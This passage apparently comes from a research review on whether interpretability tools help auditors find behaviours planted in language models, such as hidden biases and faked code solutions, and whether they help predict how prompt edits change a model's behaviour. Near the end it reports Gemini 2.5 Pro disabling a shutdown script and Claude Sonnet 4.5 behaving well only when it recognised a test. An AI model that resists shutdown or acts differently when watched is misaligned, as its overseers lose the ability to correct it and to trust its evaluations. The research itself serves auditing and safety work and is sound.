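In the first version of the benchmark, about 11% of the KTO training pairs had a user's message where the assistant's reply should have been. As a result, some target models finished their answer and then invented the user's response to it. The worst-affected model did this in 66.3% of its replies to a set of test prompts. Sheshadri and colleagues corrected the data, retrained the KTO models and repeated all the experiments. Retraining reduced that model's rate to 0.6%. The success rate for chatting fell only from about 37% to 35.5%, and the automated black-box tools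 still did best.

### The model that disliked AI regulation

SAEs had one of their clearest successes with a document-trained model that is sceptical of AI regulation only when a conversation turns to specific legislation. An investigator found this behaviour in 1 of 16 runs without a tool and in 8 of 16 with an SAE.

The SAE tool had already run the target on general prompts and filtered out features that formed no coherent theme. The remaining features included some for AI governance, regulation and criticism of government. The investigator took these as a hint and kept asking the target about AI policy until it noticed that the target objected to rules for AI in particular.

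| Tool | Successful runs out of 16 |
|---|---|
| Chat only | 1 |
| SAE | 8 |
| Activation oracle | 14 |
| Automated prefilling | 15 |
| Automated text completion | 15 |

Peng and colleagues' defence of SAEs implies this kind of uplift. If the SAE made no difference, a gap as large as 1 against 8 would appear in fewer than 2% of experiments. However, the researchers picked this example from 672 combinations of target and tool, and among so many, a few large gaps would probably arise by chance. Luck is still an unlikely explanation here, because the features directly indicate the answer.

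A better reason to be cautious is that this model was one of 12 targets the researchers had set aside for developing their tools. They chose the SAE tool's filter setting because it gave the most useful output on those 12, so the result doesn't show how well the tool would do on a model its designers had never seen. More importantly, two black-box tools found the same behaviour almost every time, so an auditor who had them would have gained little from the SAE.

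No white-box tool helped with another model, which praises Anthropic researchers. Chatting with it rarely reveals this behaviour because the investigator has no reason to mention an employer. When automated user sampling had the target write the user's side of a conversation, the target often wrote users who said they were from Anthropic. The investigator then introduced itself the same way and saw the target respond differently. It found the behaviour in 15 of 16 runs on the document-trained version and 14 of 16 on the transcript-trained version. Both versions had the weaker training against confession.

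### Why good evidence did not always help

Sheshadri and colleagues also tested their tools without the investigator. In one test, a language model read all of a tool's output and made ten guesses at the planted behaviour. In another, a model that had been told the behaviour judged whether each piece of output would point an auditor towards it. Some tools produced relevant evidence in these tests but helped the investigator little or not at all. The researchers call this the tool-to-agent gap.

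The investigator never tried text completion in two thirds of the runs that offered it. When it could prefill the target's answer, it often used words the target would probably have used anyway. Automation helped because it produced many varied inputs without relying on the investigator to think of them.

Other tools distracted the investigator. When it read Petri's summaries, it asked the target about a third as many questions as it did without a tool, and in half of these runs it was checking ideas from the summaries, such as self-preservation. The summaries helped with the model that agrees with mistaken users, whose behaviour it identified in 41 of 64 runs instead of 17. But with the model that withholds information to protect animals, its successes fell from 60 to 37. Targets steered towards honesty often claimed to have faults they didn't have, and the investigator went looking for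 those faults.

In other runs the evidence was good, but the investigator misunderstood it. For the model that fakes solutions to programming problems, the SAE listed features about the input and output formats of programming contests. The investigator asked the target general questions about puzzles and code, and never tested whether it was hardcoding answers. Petri's summaries of another model described its growing enthusiasm quite directly, but the investigator mistook this for sycophancy.

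*Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review of interpretability for safety, notes that activation oracles have not clearly helped investigating agents and describes getting much more out of such tools as an open problem.

### The reply that better investigators would close the gap

A defender of white-box tools can argue that Haiku 4.5 was too weak to use them. Automation gives this argument some support, because it raised text completion from about 35% to 58% without giving the investigator any new kind of access. A tool can therefore seem less useful than it is when the investigator uses it poorly.

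But a stronger investigator would also be better at chatting. Suppose a weak investigator wins 35% of the time by chatting and 37% with an SAE, while a strong one wins 60% and 62%. The SAE's uplift is two percentage points for both. To support the reply, uplift has to grow with the investigator's ability. For the tool to be worth using, its uplift also has to exceed that of the best black-box tool.

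AuditBench makes this fairly easy to test. Researchers could save each tool's output and give the same output to several investigators of increasing ability. Each investigator would audit the same targets with no tool, with a white-box tool and with automated text completion. Before the first run, a defender would state how much the white-box tool's uplift should rise between the weakest investigator and the strongest. The test should concentrate on targets for which the saved output contains real evidence that an investigator could use. Researchers could also give some investigators the output from the wrong target. If those investigators improve just as much, the improvement doesn't come from the content of the output.

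There is little evidence for the reply so far. AuditBench used only one investigator. Minder, Dumas and colleagues tested other models with planted behaviours in *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences* (2025), and found that a white-box tool helped a weaker agent even more than a stronger one. That is the opposite of what the reply predicts, though their tool's output was unusually easy to read.

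A better tool can also raise the score when the investigator stays the same. Shenoy, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Introspection Adapters*, trained a small set of extra weights on hundreds of models with known planted behaviours. A new model with these weights attached tends to describe its own habits when asked. AuditBench's standard investigator succeeded in 59% of runs with this tool, 53% with the next best tool and 44% with the best white-box tool. These comparisons predate the correction of the KTO models.

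The adapter got at least one correct description from 50 of the 56 models, so even here the investigator missed or misjudged some good evidence. But the investigator did much better with plain statements than with lists of features. The adapter doesn't read activations, so its success is little evidence about SAEs or oracles. Progress on the hardest models may also be slow. *WaXup* (2026) tested a newer way of training such reports on smaller versions of the AuditBench models. The share of correct reports rose by only 0.36 percentage points on the models trained with both documents and KTO.

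### Traces of narrow training

The SAE's features for AI regulation were active even though the tool's 50 prompts were general and did not ask about legislation. The target may have connected questions about itself with its hidden bias. Training on a single subject may also have left that subject in the model's activations regardless of the prompt.

Minder and colleagues showed that the second explanation is often right for planted models. They ran 10,000 ordinary web texts through a model before and after finetuning, and computed

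δ = average of (activation after finetuning − activation before finetuning)

for each of the first five tokens. The texts had nothing to do with the finetuning, so δ ought to reveal little about it. Yet in a model finetuned on risky financial advice, the words that δ favoured included "stocks", "options" and "investments". The researchers also added δ to the model's activations while asking for a joke about a barista and a quantum physicist. The model offered investment advice.

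They tried this on 33 models with planted facts, habits or secrets. An agent running on GPT-5 received the words and the steered text and had to describe what the finetuning was for. It was scored from 1 to 5, where 2 usually meant it had found the broad topic and higher scores required details.

| What the agent had | Score of at least 2 | Score of at least 4 |
|---|---|---|
| Traces and five questions to the models | 91% | 30% |
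| Traces and no questions | 82% | 24% |
| 50 questions and no traces | 39% | 1% |

Minder and colleagues regard this apparent success for white-box tools mainly as a warning about the models, which they suspect are overfitted. If every training example is about baking cakes, a model can lower its training error by representing cakes all the time. To test this, they replaced the part of the activation that lies along δ with its value from the original model. Predictions on the finetuning data got worse, but two of the three models tested predicted ordinary web text better than before, as one would expect if δ had been interfering.

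Mixing ordinary text into the finetuning data removed most of the trace. One unrelated example for every ten relevant ones clearly weakened it, and with equal amounts of each, the agent's average score no longer rose above 2. The mixing also made some models learn the planted facts less well. Broad chat training, which is closer to how companies train their products, left little or no trace.

This may partly explain where white-box tools helped on AuditBench. They gave an average gain only on document-trained models, whose synthetic documents all concerned the planted behaviour. The training data for transcript-trained models contained as many ordinary chats as relevant ones. The explanation is incomplete, though, because white-box tools also did badly on document-trained models after KTO.

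Cywiński, Ryd and colleagues (2025) built three kinds of model with a secret for *Eliciting Secret Knowledge from Language Models*: Taboo models, models that follow an encoded instruction, and models that know the user's gender but deny knowing it. In an early draft, the Taboo and gender models were trained without ordinary chats, and white-box tools did unrealistically well on the Taboo models. Mixing ordinary chats into the training changed the results.

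In the final version, a small auditor model had to guess the secret. The best methods were to begin the target's answer with words such as "My secret is:", or to have the target write the user's next message. On the gender and encoded-instruction models, these black-box methods succeeded more than 90% of the time. The logit lens and SAEs also beat an auditor that was given only the conversation, but by a smaller margin. When the same tools were applied to the original model instead of the finetuned one, they mostly gave no benefit, so the signal came from the planted secret. A model can refuse a direct question without representing the secret internally, which leaves nothing for white-box tools to find.

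### The same behaviour in differently trained models

A behaviour that appears more often is probably easier to detect, and AuditBench doesn't match its target models for frequency. Its document-trained models may therefore be easier to audit because they show the behaviour more often, not because of how researchers planted it. *The Model Organism Lottery* (Szablewski, Konar-Steenberg and colleagues, July 2026) controlled for frequency.

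The researchers trained 61 small models, each with about a billion parameters, to show one of three harmless quirks. The models either treat certain false facts about baking cakes as true, favour Italian food, or mention submarines whenever the conversation is about the military. Six of the seven training methods finetune a finished model on transcripts, documents, or pairs of better and worse answers, each with or without unrelated data. The seventh, called "integrated", changes the data from one stage of the model's original training, for example by rewriting answers about food to favour Italian dishes, and then repeats that stage. It is meant to resemble how a quirk might arise by accident.

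The researchers adjusted the amount of data and the learning rate until models with the same quirk showed it about equally often when the subject came up. Almost all were within six percentage points of the integrated version. The models also had to avoid showing the quirk in other conversations, where it appeared in 0.14% of replies on average. Finally, a language model that hadn't been told the quirk read samples of each model's ordinary output. It could rarely identify the quirk, except in some of the document-trained submarine models, which the researchers left out of the main results.

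Even with these controls, the training method made a large difference to what white-box tools could find. The researchers then used the trained models as teachers for 96 more, by finetuning a fresh model of another family on each teacher's replies. They had an activation oracle describe each model's activations on unrelated prompts, and a language model tried to name the quirk from the descriptions:

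| Models | Correct guesses |
|---|---|
| Trained directly, all methods | 41.1% |
| Trained directly, integrated method | 10.8% |
| Taught by another model, all teachers | 16.3% |
| Taught by a model trained on documents | 21.7% |
| Taught by a model trained on transcripts | 28.9% |
| Taught by a model trained on pairs of answers | 5.6% |

Szablewski and colleagues suggest that the usual training data has an unnatural style that makes a quirk stand out inside the model. A model trained on another model's replies may not pick up that style, because the replies that show the quirk are fairly ordinary.

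The ranking of training methods also changed with the quirk, and sometimes with the model family. When the researchers replaced the submarine data with synthetic examples, the quirk became harder to find, although the models showed it as often as before. Changing only the order of the training data made little difference, so chance in training is unlikely to explain the larger gaps.

One result conflicts with Minder and colleagues' advice. Mixing in an equal amount of unrelated data clearly lowered the oracle's accuracy in two of eight comparisons, clearly raised it in two and left it about the same in four. Mixing may still remove the trace that Minder and colleagues found, but it doesn't guarantee a harder test.

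The study used models with a billion parameters, which can't support anything as complicated as strategic deception, and white-box tools may work better on larger models. SAEs gave so little usable signal that the researchers left them out of the main comparison. The researchers also designed the quirks to be hard to find from ordinary output, so the study can't show whether white-box tools beat black-box ones. It does show that a tool's success on one model with a planted quirk is weak evidence that it will work on another, even when both models behave in nearly the same way.

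### Models damaged by their training

Planting a behaviour can also make a model harder to interpret. Wang, Bau and Wallace (2026), in *How to train your model organism*, re-examined 19 of the Lottery models and measured how much of the original model's general ability each had kept. The logit lens revealed more about the quirk in models that had kept more of their knowledge and conversational skill.

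Wang and colleagues found something similar in models from *Pando*, the benchmark that compares white-box tools with black-box prompting. *Pando* argues that planted rules are a favourable setting, so tools that struggle there are unlikely to cope with real audits. But the published models had lost some of their ability to chat, and their step-by-step reasoning no longer resembled the original model's. When the team retrained 80 of them with a gentler method, the logit lens tended to improve most where general ability recovered most. For that tool at least, the setting was less favourable than *Pando* assumes.

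Wang and colleagues then planted medical biases, such as recommending lower doses for Asian patients, and had an agent audit 163 models. SAEs, honesty steering and a refined version of the logit lens all improved on black-box auditing for the models with a racial bias, but steering made the results worse for those with an age bias. Preserving a model's general ability did not always make its bias easier to read. Among models with a gender bias, the refined logit lens revealed less about those that kept more of their conversational skill.

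This complicates another possible reply, that white-box tools lose on AuditBench because its targets are unnatural. If so, uplift should grow as planted models become more realistic. The retrained Pando models support this, but the Lottery's integrated models count against it, since they were the most realistic in that study and among the hardest to read. Anyone who makes this reply would therefore need to say beforehand which kind of realism matters, because training a quirk in naturally and preserving the model's abilities can affect the same tool in opposite ways.

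## Predicting behaviour that nobody planted

Researchers plant behaviours so that they know the right answer, but models also do many strange things that nobody trained them to do. They misread code, invent file names and turn comic stories into tales of psychological decline. A method that explained such behaviour would be useful to any developer, but explanations are hard to score when nobody knows the true cause.

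In *Would this change your answer?* (August 2026), Karvonen, Ong, Kantamneni and Marks partly avoided this problem by testing whether interpretability tools help an agent predict how a change to the prompt will alter a model's behaviour. Anyone can check such a prediction by running the changed prompt.

### Judging an explanation by its predictions

Chen, Zhong and colleagues (2023), in *Do Models Explain Themselves?*, applied this idea to explanations written in ordinary language. They measured counterfactual simulatability, which is how well an explanation lets a person predict what the model will do on related inputs. Suppose a model says eagles can fly and explains that all birds can. A reader would expect it to say penguins can fly too. If it says they can't, the explanation has misled the reader about the model.

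Their main measure was

precision = correct predictions / predictions the explanation allowed

Questions don't count if the explanation implied no answer to them. Explanations from GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 had a precision of only about 80% on yes-or-no questions, and the explanations people found more plausible were no more precise. For example, GPT-4 answered that a bacon sandwich would be hard to find in Casablanca because people in Morocco seldom eat pork. But when asked whether pork belly would be hard to find there, it answered no.

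A predictor might guess the model's answers well without any explanation, so *Not All Explanations Simulate Equally* (2026) compares the predictor's guesses with and without the explanation. Karvonen and colleagues made the same comparison, using an interpretability tool's output as the explanation.

### The CHIVE pipeline

To find enough cases, the researchers built CHIVE (Counterfactual Hypothesis Investigation Via Edits), an automated pipeline with four stages:

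1. **Sample.** The model under study answers each prompt 30 times. The main evaluation started from 4,714 prompts, mostly from WildChat, a collection of real conversations with chatbots.
2. **Screen.** Claude Opus 4.6 reads the answers and looks for unexpected behaviour that occurs at least 30% of the time. It also writes a yes-or-no question for recognising the behaviour in a single answer, and nobody changes this question afterwards.
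3. **Investigate.** An Opus agent edits the prompt, collects 30 new answers and repeats this with other edits, usually 10 to 15 times. Another model applies the fixed question to every answer.
4. **Verify.** A judge rates from 1 to 10 how well the experiments support the agent's explanation. The evaluation uses only investigations that score at least 8.

One investigation concerned a short function, randomNum(max, min), which multiplies a random fraction by "max", rounds down and adds "min". With the inputs 10 and 2, it returns whole numbers from 2 to 11. Google's Gemma-3-27B usually traced these steps correctly but then said that the function returned 2 to 9. It misstated the range in 26 of 30 answers, but in only 1 of 30 after the agent renamed the parameters "a" and "b".

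| Change to the prompt | Answers with the wrong range |
|---|---|
| None | 87% |
| Parameters renamed "a" and "b" | 3% |
| Only "max" renamed, to "a" | 17% |
| Only "min" renamed, to "offset" | 7% |
| Parameters renamed "upper" and "lower" | 57% |
| Comment added to explain what each parameter does | 73% |
| Surrounding code removed | 93% |
| Request to look for bugs | 43% |

The agent concluded that the two names together led Gemma to expect a range from "min" to "max". This fits the table well, because names with a similar meaning caused many errors and renaming either parameter prevented most of them. But the agent also rejected the idea that Gemma was reluctant to point out a bug, even though asking for bugs halved the error rate. Karvonen and colleagues expect many of these written explanations to be partly wrong, so they score predictions only against the measured rates.

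### From experiments to test questions

Each test question is a claim that a particular edit changes how often the behaviour occurs by at least 30 percentage points. The researchers count a claim as true if the measured change was at least 50 points, count it as false if the change was at most 15, and leave out anything in between. Renaming both parameters changed the error rate by 83 points, so that claim is true. Adding the comment changed it by about 14 points, so that claim would be false. The request for bugs changed it by between 15 and 50 points, so it is left out.

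The wide gap reduces the effect of chance, because with 30 answers before the edit and 30 after, an edit that does nothing will almost never appear to change the rate by 50 points. The false claims are also reasonably hard to spot, because each describes an edit that the investigating agent chose to try. The model that wrote the descriptions had no access to the results, so its wording could not reveal them.

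Three filters then removed unsuitable claims. One required a concrete mechanism, which excluded cases such as a story whose heroine changes from Sarah to Anna after trivial edits. Another had an agent repeat the described edit to check whether the same result occurred. The last removed claims based on edits that changed several things at once. For Gemma, the filters and a step to balance true and false claims reduced 4,433 claims to 1,294.

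The filters could have removed the claims on which tools help most, but the researchers found no uplift on the full 4,433 either.

### No gain over reading the transcript

The predictor, Claude Opus 4.8, read the transcript (the prompt and Gemma's answer) and one claim, and gave the probability that the claim was true. It did this with the transcript alone and with each of three tools, which it could call up to five times per claim. With the first tool, it could ask an activation oracle questions about a passage. With the other two, it could choose up to 32 tokens per call and get either an NLA's description or the 15 most active SAE features at each token.

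Karvonen and colleagues repeated the test with predictors from OpenAI and Google. The table gives each predictor's AUC at telling true claims from false ones:

| Predictor | Transcript only | With activation oracle | With NLA | With SAE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.8 | 0.814 | 0.810 | 0.808 | 0.812 |
| GPT-5.5 | 0.819 | 0.810 | 0.812 | 0.809 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 0.793 | 0.784 | 0.654 | 0.746 |

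No tool improved any predictor's score, and the NLA and the SAE made Gemini clearly worse. The researchers then varied how often Opus could call a tool and how many tokens it could inspect. The differences from the transcript-only score ranged from −0.012 to +0.004, and every 95% confidence interval included zero. Trying many settings on the same claims normally makes a tool look better than it is, so the lack of gain is more convincing.

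To help the predictor use the tools better, they also rewrote the prompts by hand and had Claude Fable 5 spend a night optimising the prompts and settings for each tool. On short transcripts, they gave the predictor the NLA's description of every token, in case it had been choosing the wrong tokens. None of this produced uplift. The tools also didn't help with another target model, Qwen3-8B, whether or not it reasoned step by step before answering.

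This result counts against the reply that the investigators are too weak to use the tools. The investigator on AuditBench was a small model, but here three of the strongest models available gained nothing from the tools. A later model may still do better.

An unfair test is also unlikely to explain the result. All four researchers had helped to develop activation oracles, and three had worked on NLAs, so they had good reason to want these tools to succeed. The baseline was also far from perfect, unlike the one in DeepMind's test of harmful requests. Nobody knows the highest achievable score, because some effects may be impossible to predict without running the edit. But some improvement was possible, at least on the unfiltered claims, because a copy of Qwen3-8B trained on CHIVE data predicted the original model's behaviour slightly better than Opus did from the transcript, by 0.015 in AUC.

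### The missing link between cause and behaviour

The tools usually described the part of the prompt that mattered and the behaviour it produced, but almost never connected the two. The researchers checked this on 479 true claims, using a language model to read the NLA's descriptions. They explicitly named the edited feature as the cause of the behaviour for only three claims (0.6%). Reading the descriptions of every token in the transcript, instead of only those the predictor had chosen, raised this to 1.2%.

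The NLA gave at least one vaguer hint for 47% of true claims and 30% of false ones, so the hints carried some information. But most of that information was already visible in the transcript, so adding the hints to the transcript-only prediction raised the AUC by just 0.001.

*Current Activation Oracles Are Hard to Use on Safety-Relevant Tasks* describes a similar problem called text inversion. Much of an oracle's training consists of predicting the text near an activation, so the oracle can often answer a question by paraphrasing that text. The answer may be correct, but someone with the transcript learns nothing new from it.

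The tools did shift the predictor's answers, usually towards "this edit will have no effect". With the NLA, accuracy fell from 73% to 63% on true claims and rose from 74% to 81% on false ones. The predictor seems to have taken a lack of evidence in the descriptions as a sign that the edit didn't matter.

Two examples from earlier runs show how this could help or hurt. In the first, a user asked for a small model to power a chatbot, and Gemma recommended MiniLM, which can't generate text. The predictor estimated the probability that Gemma would change its recommendation if the prompt required replies in natural language. The NLA's descriptions never mentioned that some models can't write, so the predictor correctly lowered its estimate from 0.50 to 0.25. In the second, Gemma had to write an introduction for the headline "Gilligans Island Star Gave The Crew More Than Expected", and it invented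 a story about secret donations to charity. Changing "Crew" to "Fans" stopped this, but the predictor had wrongly lowered its probability of that result from 0.34 to 0.20 because the NLA's description of "Crew" mentioned only an old television show.

In a third case, the NLA's descriptions pointed to the wrong cause. Gemma had to look up a streamer's goals on the video site Twitch, but the user had not named a channel. Gemma used "xqc", copied from the default setting of an unrelated tool in the prompt. The descriptions referred to lists of famous streamers, and xQc is a famous streamer. Based on these descriptions, the predictor forecast that changing the default would make no difference, but Gemma stopped using "xqc" when the default was changed.

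This also suggests why the same kinds of tool did better on planted behaviour, which can show up in the activations as a concept that the conversation never mentions. In CHIVE's cases, the cause is already in the prompt, among other possible causes. *On the Monitorability of Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) argues more generally that a tool that reads activations can beat a transcript reader only on information missing from the input, such as a secret learned in finetuning.

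That argument assumes a reader who extracts everything in the transcript, but real readers miss things. *Evaluating and Improving Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) had Qwen3-8B infer facts about authors from their writing, such as the native language of someone who had written an essay in English. Qwen was more accurate with NLA descriptions of a few activations than with the text itself, under almost all of 32 phrasings of the question. The descriptions apparently contained information that Qwen represented but could not readily report. But a stronger reader might have noticed the same clues in the text, and identifying an author's native language is a different task from saying what caused a behaviour.

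### Whether the model knows more than its readers

The activations may not contain the link between cause and behaviour, or they may contain it in a form that current tools can't extract. One way to investigate is to train a model to predict its own behaviour. If the model can use its internal states, it should predict that behaviour better than another model trained on the same examples.

Karvonen and colleagues tested whether Qwen3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B could each predict their own behaviour better than the other model could. They trained each model on about 24,000 claims about itself, and trained a copy of the other model on the same claims. In both cases, the other model predicted the target's behaviour just as well as the target did. Both may have learned what the target tends to do without using any information that only the target has. The researchers suggest that a model might still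 show an advantage in predicting itself if given more training data.

*Training Language Models for Introspective Oversight* (2026) reports a different result from November. It trains Qwen3.6-27B to answer questions about its own behaviour in a separate role, called the observer, partly with data made by the CHIVE method. The observer has the same weights as the assistant and can use the activations that produced the assistant's answer. The researchers tested it on misbehaviour that nobody had planted through finetuning, such as flattery, lying under pressure and cheating on programming tasks:

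| Method | Average AUC |
|---|---|
| Observer | 0.907 |
| Another model reading the transcript | 0.828 |
| Activation oracle | 0.796 |
| Asking the assistant directly | 0.776 |
| Two larger models trained on the observer's data | 0.684 and 0.647 |

The last row suggests that the observer benefits from access to its own internal states. But both larger models did worse than a transcript reader with no such training, so they may just be poor monitors. A fairer comparison would use an outside model that was as good as Qwen at the task before training. The observer's lead also nearly disappeared when it and the transcript reader reasoned before answering (0.823 against 0.822).

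For activation oracles, the two studies agree. Reading the transcript worked at least as well, on different models and different kinds of question.

### Could a model have guessed the NLA findings?

The CHIVE test gives the predictor a possible cause, and the predictor must judge whether it is the right one. A defender of interpretability tools can reply, much as Peng and colleagues did for SAEs, that the tools are for generating hypotheses. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues recommend NLAs for this purpose.

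Karvonen and colleagues therefore went back to four case studies from the NLA paper:

- **Language switching.** Mismatched training examples led the model to answer English prompts in Russian and other languages.
- **Misreported tool result.** A calculator returned a wrong answer, and the model gave the right one without mentioning the conflict, because it had already worked out the sum itself.
- **Planning in poetry.** The model chose its rhyme before starting the second line of a couplet.
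- **Answer thrashing.** The model kept giving a wrong answer that its own reasoning contradicted, because it had memorised the problem with an incorrect answer.

The researchers described each behaviour to two older models, Claude Opus 4.1 and 4.5, without giving the cause, and asked for their five best hypotheses. Both models' training data ended before the NLA paper appeared, so neither could have learned the answers from it. Each model made ten attempts per case, and Opus 4.8 judged whether any hypothesis matched the published cause.

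| Case | Opus 4.1, first guess | Opus 4.1, first three | Opus 4.5, first guess | Opus 4.5, first three |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Language switching | 9/10 | 10/10 | 3/10 | 6/10 |
| Misreported tool result | 10/10 | 10/10 | 10/10 | 10/10 |
| Planning in poetry | 2/10 | 8/10 | 7/10 | 10/10 |
| Answer thrashing | 10/10 | 10/10 | 6/10 | 10/10 |

Both models usually found the published cause within three guesses, without access to activations. This weakens the case studies as evidence for the reply, because someone who had noticed the behaviour could have got the same hypothesis by asking a chatbot.

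The test is small, though, and the researchers already knew the causes when they wrote the descriptions, so they may have unintentionally emphasised relevant details. Any larger test should use descriptions written by people who don't know the causes.

Two of the four cases were also poor examples of hypothesis generation. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues had suspected memorised answers before they used an NLA on answer thrashing, and the poetry case repeated a finding that other Anthropic researchers had already published. The older models may have been trained on text about that finding. Language switching is the best example of an NLA leading researchers to a new cause, and Opus 4.5 had its lowest score on that case.

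A defender could accept that models can guess the cause and argue that an NLA helps researchers choose among the guesses. In the language case, the NLA's early references to Russian made some explanations more likely than others. But the main CHIVE test measures something close to this ability to choose between possible causes, and the NLA gave no uplift there. The defender would therefore have to explain why an NLA should help in one case and not the other.

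The test also starts after somebody has noticed the behaviour. Karvonen and colleagues accept that tools may be useful for scanning many transcripts for something odd, or for forming ideas about a planted behaviour. Peng and colleagues' defence of SAEs includes searches of this kind, so the four cases barely test that defence.

The researchers expect a leading model to reach an approximately correct hypothesis within 10 to 100 guesses for nearly all behaviours that someone has already noticed. CHIVE's data could test this. A model would list possible causes for a few hundred behaviours, with and without a tool's output, and the measured effects of prompt edits would show which guesses were right. Defenders of NLAs could predict beforehand how many fewer guesses the model should need with the tool.

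### What the design excludes

The predictor could read activations but not change them, which ruled out steering and patching. It also could not try the edited prompt. With either ability, it could have run something close to the experiment whose result it was supposed to predict. The test is therefore no evidence against methods that explain a model by intervening on it.

The researchers also didn't test methods that analyse a model's weights or trace its circuits. Such methods might be better at showing why an earlier word in the prompt led to a later mistake, since they follow how one part of a computation affects another. An NLA describes one activation at a time, which may be too little to show that connection.

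The pipeline also misses rare behaviour. It ignores anything that occurs in fewer than 30% of answers, and the 50-point threshold is stricter still. Completely removing a behaviour that occurs in 40% of answers would lower its rate by only 40 points, so even that would not produce a true claim. Many of the faults that worry developers most, such as occasional deception, are much rarer than this.

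The most important exclusion is behaviour with no clean counterfactual. In a comment on *Evaluating Explanations of LLM Behavior In The Wild with Counterfactual Experiments*, the forum version of the study, Marks describes a model that refrains from serious harm because it suspects it is being tested. To check this with prompts, researchers would need a version of the scenario that the model believed was real, which is hard to build if the scenario gives the model a chance to kill someone. Another of Marks's examples is an answer with a flaw that the model recognises but that is too subtle for people to find.

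In *Principles for picking practical interpretability projects*, written before the study, Marks similarly expected interpretability to be useful where something prevents researchers from using ordinary machine learning methods. The argument therefore wasn't invented to explain away the result, but it is hard to test because researchers in these cases usually have no independent way to tell whether the tool is right.

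Karvonen and colleagues offer CHIVE as a substitute for such cases, with questions of a similar form and answers that anyone can check. They note that most of its behaviours are simpler than those in Anthropic's published safety assessments, and that more sophisticated behaviour may be represented more clearly inside the model. The assessments also often include claims about what a model believed, such as that it was allowed to bypass a permission check. Such a belief is reassuring only if the model would have stopped had it believed otherwise, which is again a prediction about a changed situation.

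Researchers could test some of these harder claims by choosing cases where a realistic counterfactual scenario is hard to build but possible. Before building and running the scenario, they would use the tool to predict the model's behaviour, record that prediction, and have someone else make one from the transcript.

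## How the results changed beliefs and research plans

Interpretability teams at Google DeepMind and Anthropic have both changed their plans since the first negative results on SAEs. It is hard to tell how much of this the tests caused, because researchers mostly described their changes of mind in words and rarely published a probability both before and after a result. AI models and their problems were also changing at the same time.

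### DeepMind puts SAE research aside

The clearest example of tests changing a research plan came in March 2025, when DeepMind's team lowered the priority of SAE research. Smith and colleagues found the result of their harmful-request test disheartening, but they write that it would not have made them change direction by itself. Kantamneni and colleagues had also reported failures on probing, Wu and colleagues on steering, and Farrell and colleagues on unlearning. The few successes that included a clear comparison with a baseline usually involved narrow tasks and simple concepts, such as whether a text is a regular expression (a pattern used to search text).

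They thought no single failure should change anyone's mind much, because nobody yet knew which tasks suit SAEs. But the failures together were stronger evidence because, as Nanda had told Marks, good uses for SAEs should not have been so hard to find. Each new failure made it less convincing to reply that researchers had picked the wrong task. This argument is strongest when the tests are independent, and these were only partly independent. The DeepMind and Kantamneni teams overlapped, and the probing and steering studies all relied mainly on Gemma 2 models, so a weakness in the SAEs for those models could have lowered several of the scores.

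The decision covered research on understanding and improving SAEs. The team still expected SAEs to be useful in some situations, especially for investigating puzzling failures, and kept them as a tool. They hoped that other researchers would work on known faults such as feature absorption, or find ways to train SAEs with much less compute. But they doubted that related methods, which they had not tested in their experiment, would transform the field soon, and suspected that the field had invested too much in SAEs.

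Smith and colleagues said they might return to SAEs if someone made significant progress on the main problems, but they did not say how much progress would be enough. In the meantime, they planned to work on model diffing, model organisms of deception, and models that reason before they answer.

### The case for pragmatic interpretability

Later in 2025, Neel Nanda, who leads the DeepMind team, went further in an interview. "This idea that we could fully understand the model hasn't really panned out," he said, as quoted in *Interview Neel Nanda on the race to read AI minds*. The interviewer, Robert Wiblin, summarised Nanda as thinking that the field's most ambitious vision is "probably dead". Nanda still thought interpretability had produced useful safety tools and could produce more.

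On 1 December 2025, Nanda, Engels and colleagues announced in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* that their team had stopped trying to fully explain how neural networks work. It would instead choose specific safety problems and try the simplest methods first. It would measure progress with proxy tasks, which can be scored objectively and stand in for goals that nobody can test directly yet. One of their examples is the 2025 auditing game, in which finding an objective planted in a model stands in for understanding what is going on inside it.

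Nanda and colleagues used their own work on SAEs to explain why proxy tasks matter. They spent much of 2024 on SAEs and found designs that reconstructed activations more accurately, but nobody knew how accurate the reconstruction had to be for an SAE to be useful. They think they learned little in the first six months about whether SAEs could make any activation readable. They learned much more from the tests on harmful requests and unlearning, and doubt they could have confidently lowered the priority of SAEs without those tests. This is the most direct testimony that test results changed a team's beliefs, although the team gave it after the decision and had reason to present that decision as well founded.

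The former SAE researchers also accepted part of the argument that SAEs are useful for discovery. They now describe SAEs as a powerful tool for finding things nobody was looking for, but recommend building a dataset once researchers know what they want to study. Peng and colleagues, who defend SAEs, had drawn much the same distinction, so the two sides largely agree here. They disagree more about how much effort should go into discovery with SAEs.

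A success with a simpler method also influenced the change. When Anthropic ran its usual alignment tests on Claude Sonnet 4.5, the rate of misbehaviour fell to zero because the model had become better at recognising tests and behaved well in them. Jack Lindsey's team at Anthropic subtracted a direction associated with recognising tests from the model's activations, and the rate rose to about 8%. SAEs did no better than this simple steering. In a talk the next day, *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability*, Nanda put this audit first among the cases that had shaped his team's new approach.

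The model's true rate of misbehaviour could be higher than 8%, because subtracting the direction only partly removed the problem. It could also be lower, because steering can create faults. In AuditBench, models steered towards honesty claimed faults they did not have.

In another of their cases, the team didn't need activations. Gemini 2.5 Pro was working through maths problems and sometimes disabled a script that would have shut it down. The researchers read its written reasoning, which suggested it was confused about whether to prioritise finishing the problems or allowing the shutdown. When they told it that shutdown had absolute priority, it always complied. White-box methods would have been expensive on such a large model, and the researchers saw no need to try them.

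The new approach includes a rule about when to give up. The team aims to find out within about two weeks whether a direction is working, and recommends that researchers who want to continue without a proxy task extend the deadline only once. Lakatos set no such deadline for a research programme. However, the team lets exploratory projects choose their proxy task after finding something interesting. Success on such a task can show that a finding is useful, but it is weaker evidence than success on a task chosen before anyone knew what the method did well.

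One commenter objected to the whole approach, arguing that the most important discoveries come from curiosity and that Newton and Darwin could not have said beforehand how their theories would change the world. Nanda and colleagues concede that this might be right, and say their own team disagrees about how much undirected research to do. They also can't rule out that more ambitious goals would succeed with more time. Another commenter, who had long been sceptical of interpretability, called the outcome entirely foreseeable. That commenter had left interpretability out of an earlier list of AI safety problems. The omission was a public commitment of a kind, but it did not predict the result of any particular test.

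The idea has spread beyond DeepMind. *Shallow Review of Technical AI Safety, 2025* (2025) lists pragmatic interpretability as its own research agenda and names Marks and Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, among others.

### Anthropic's audits and tools that write in words

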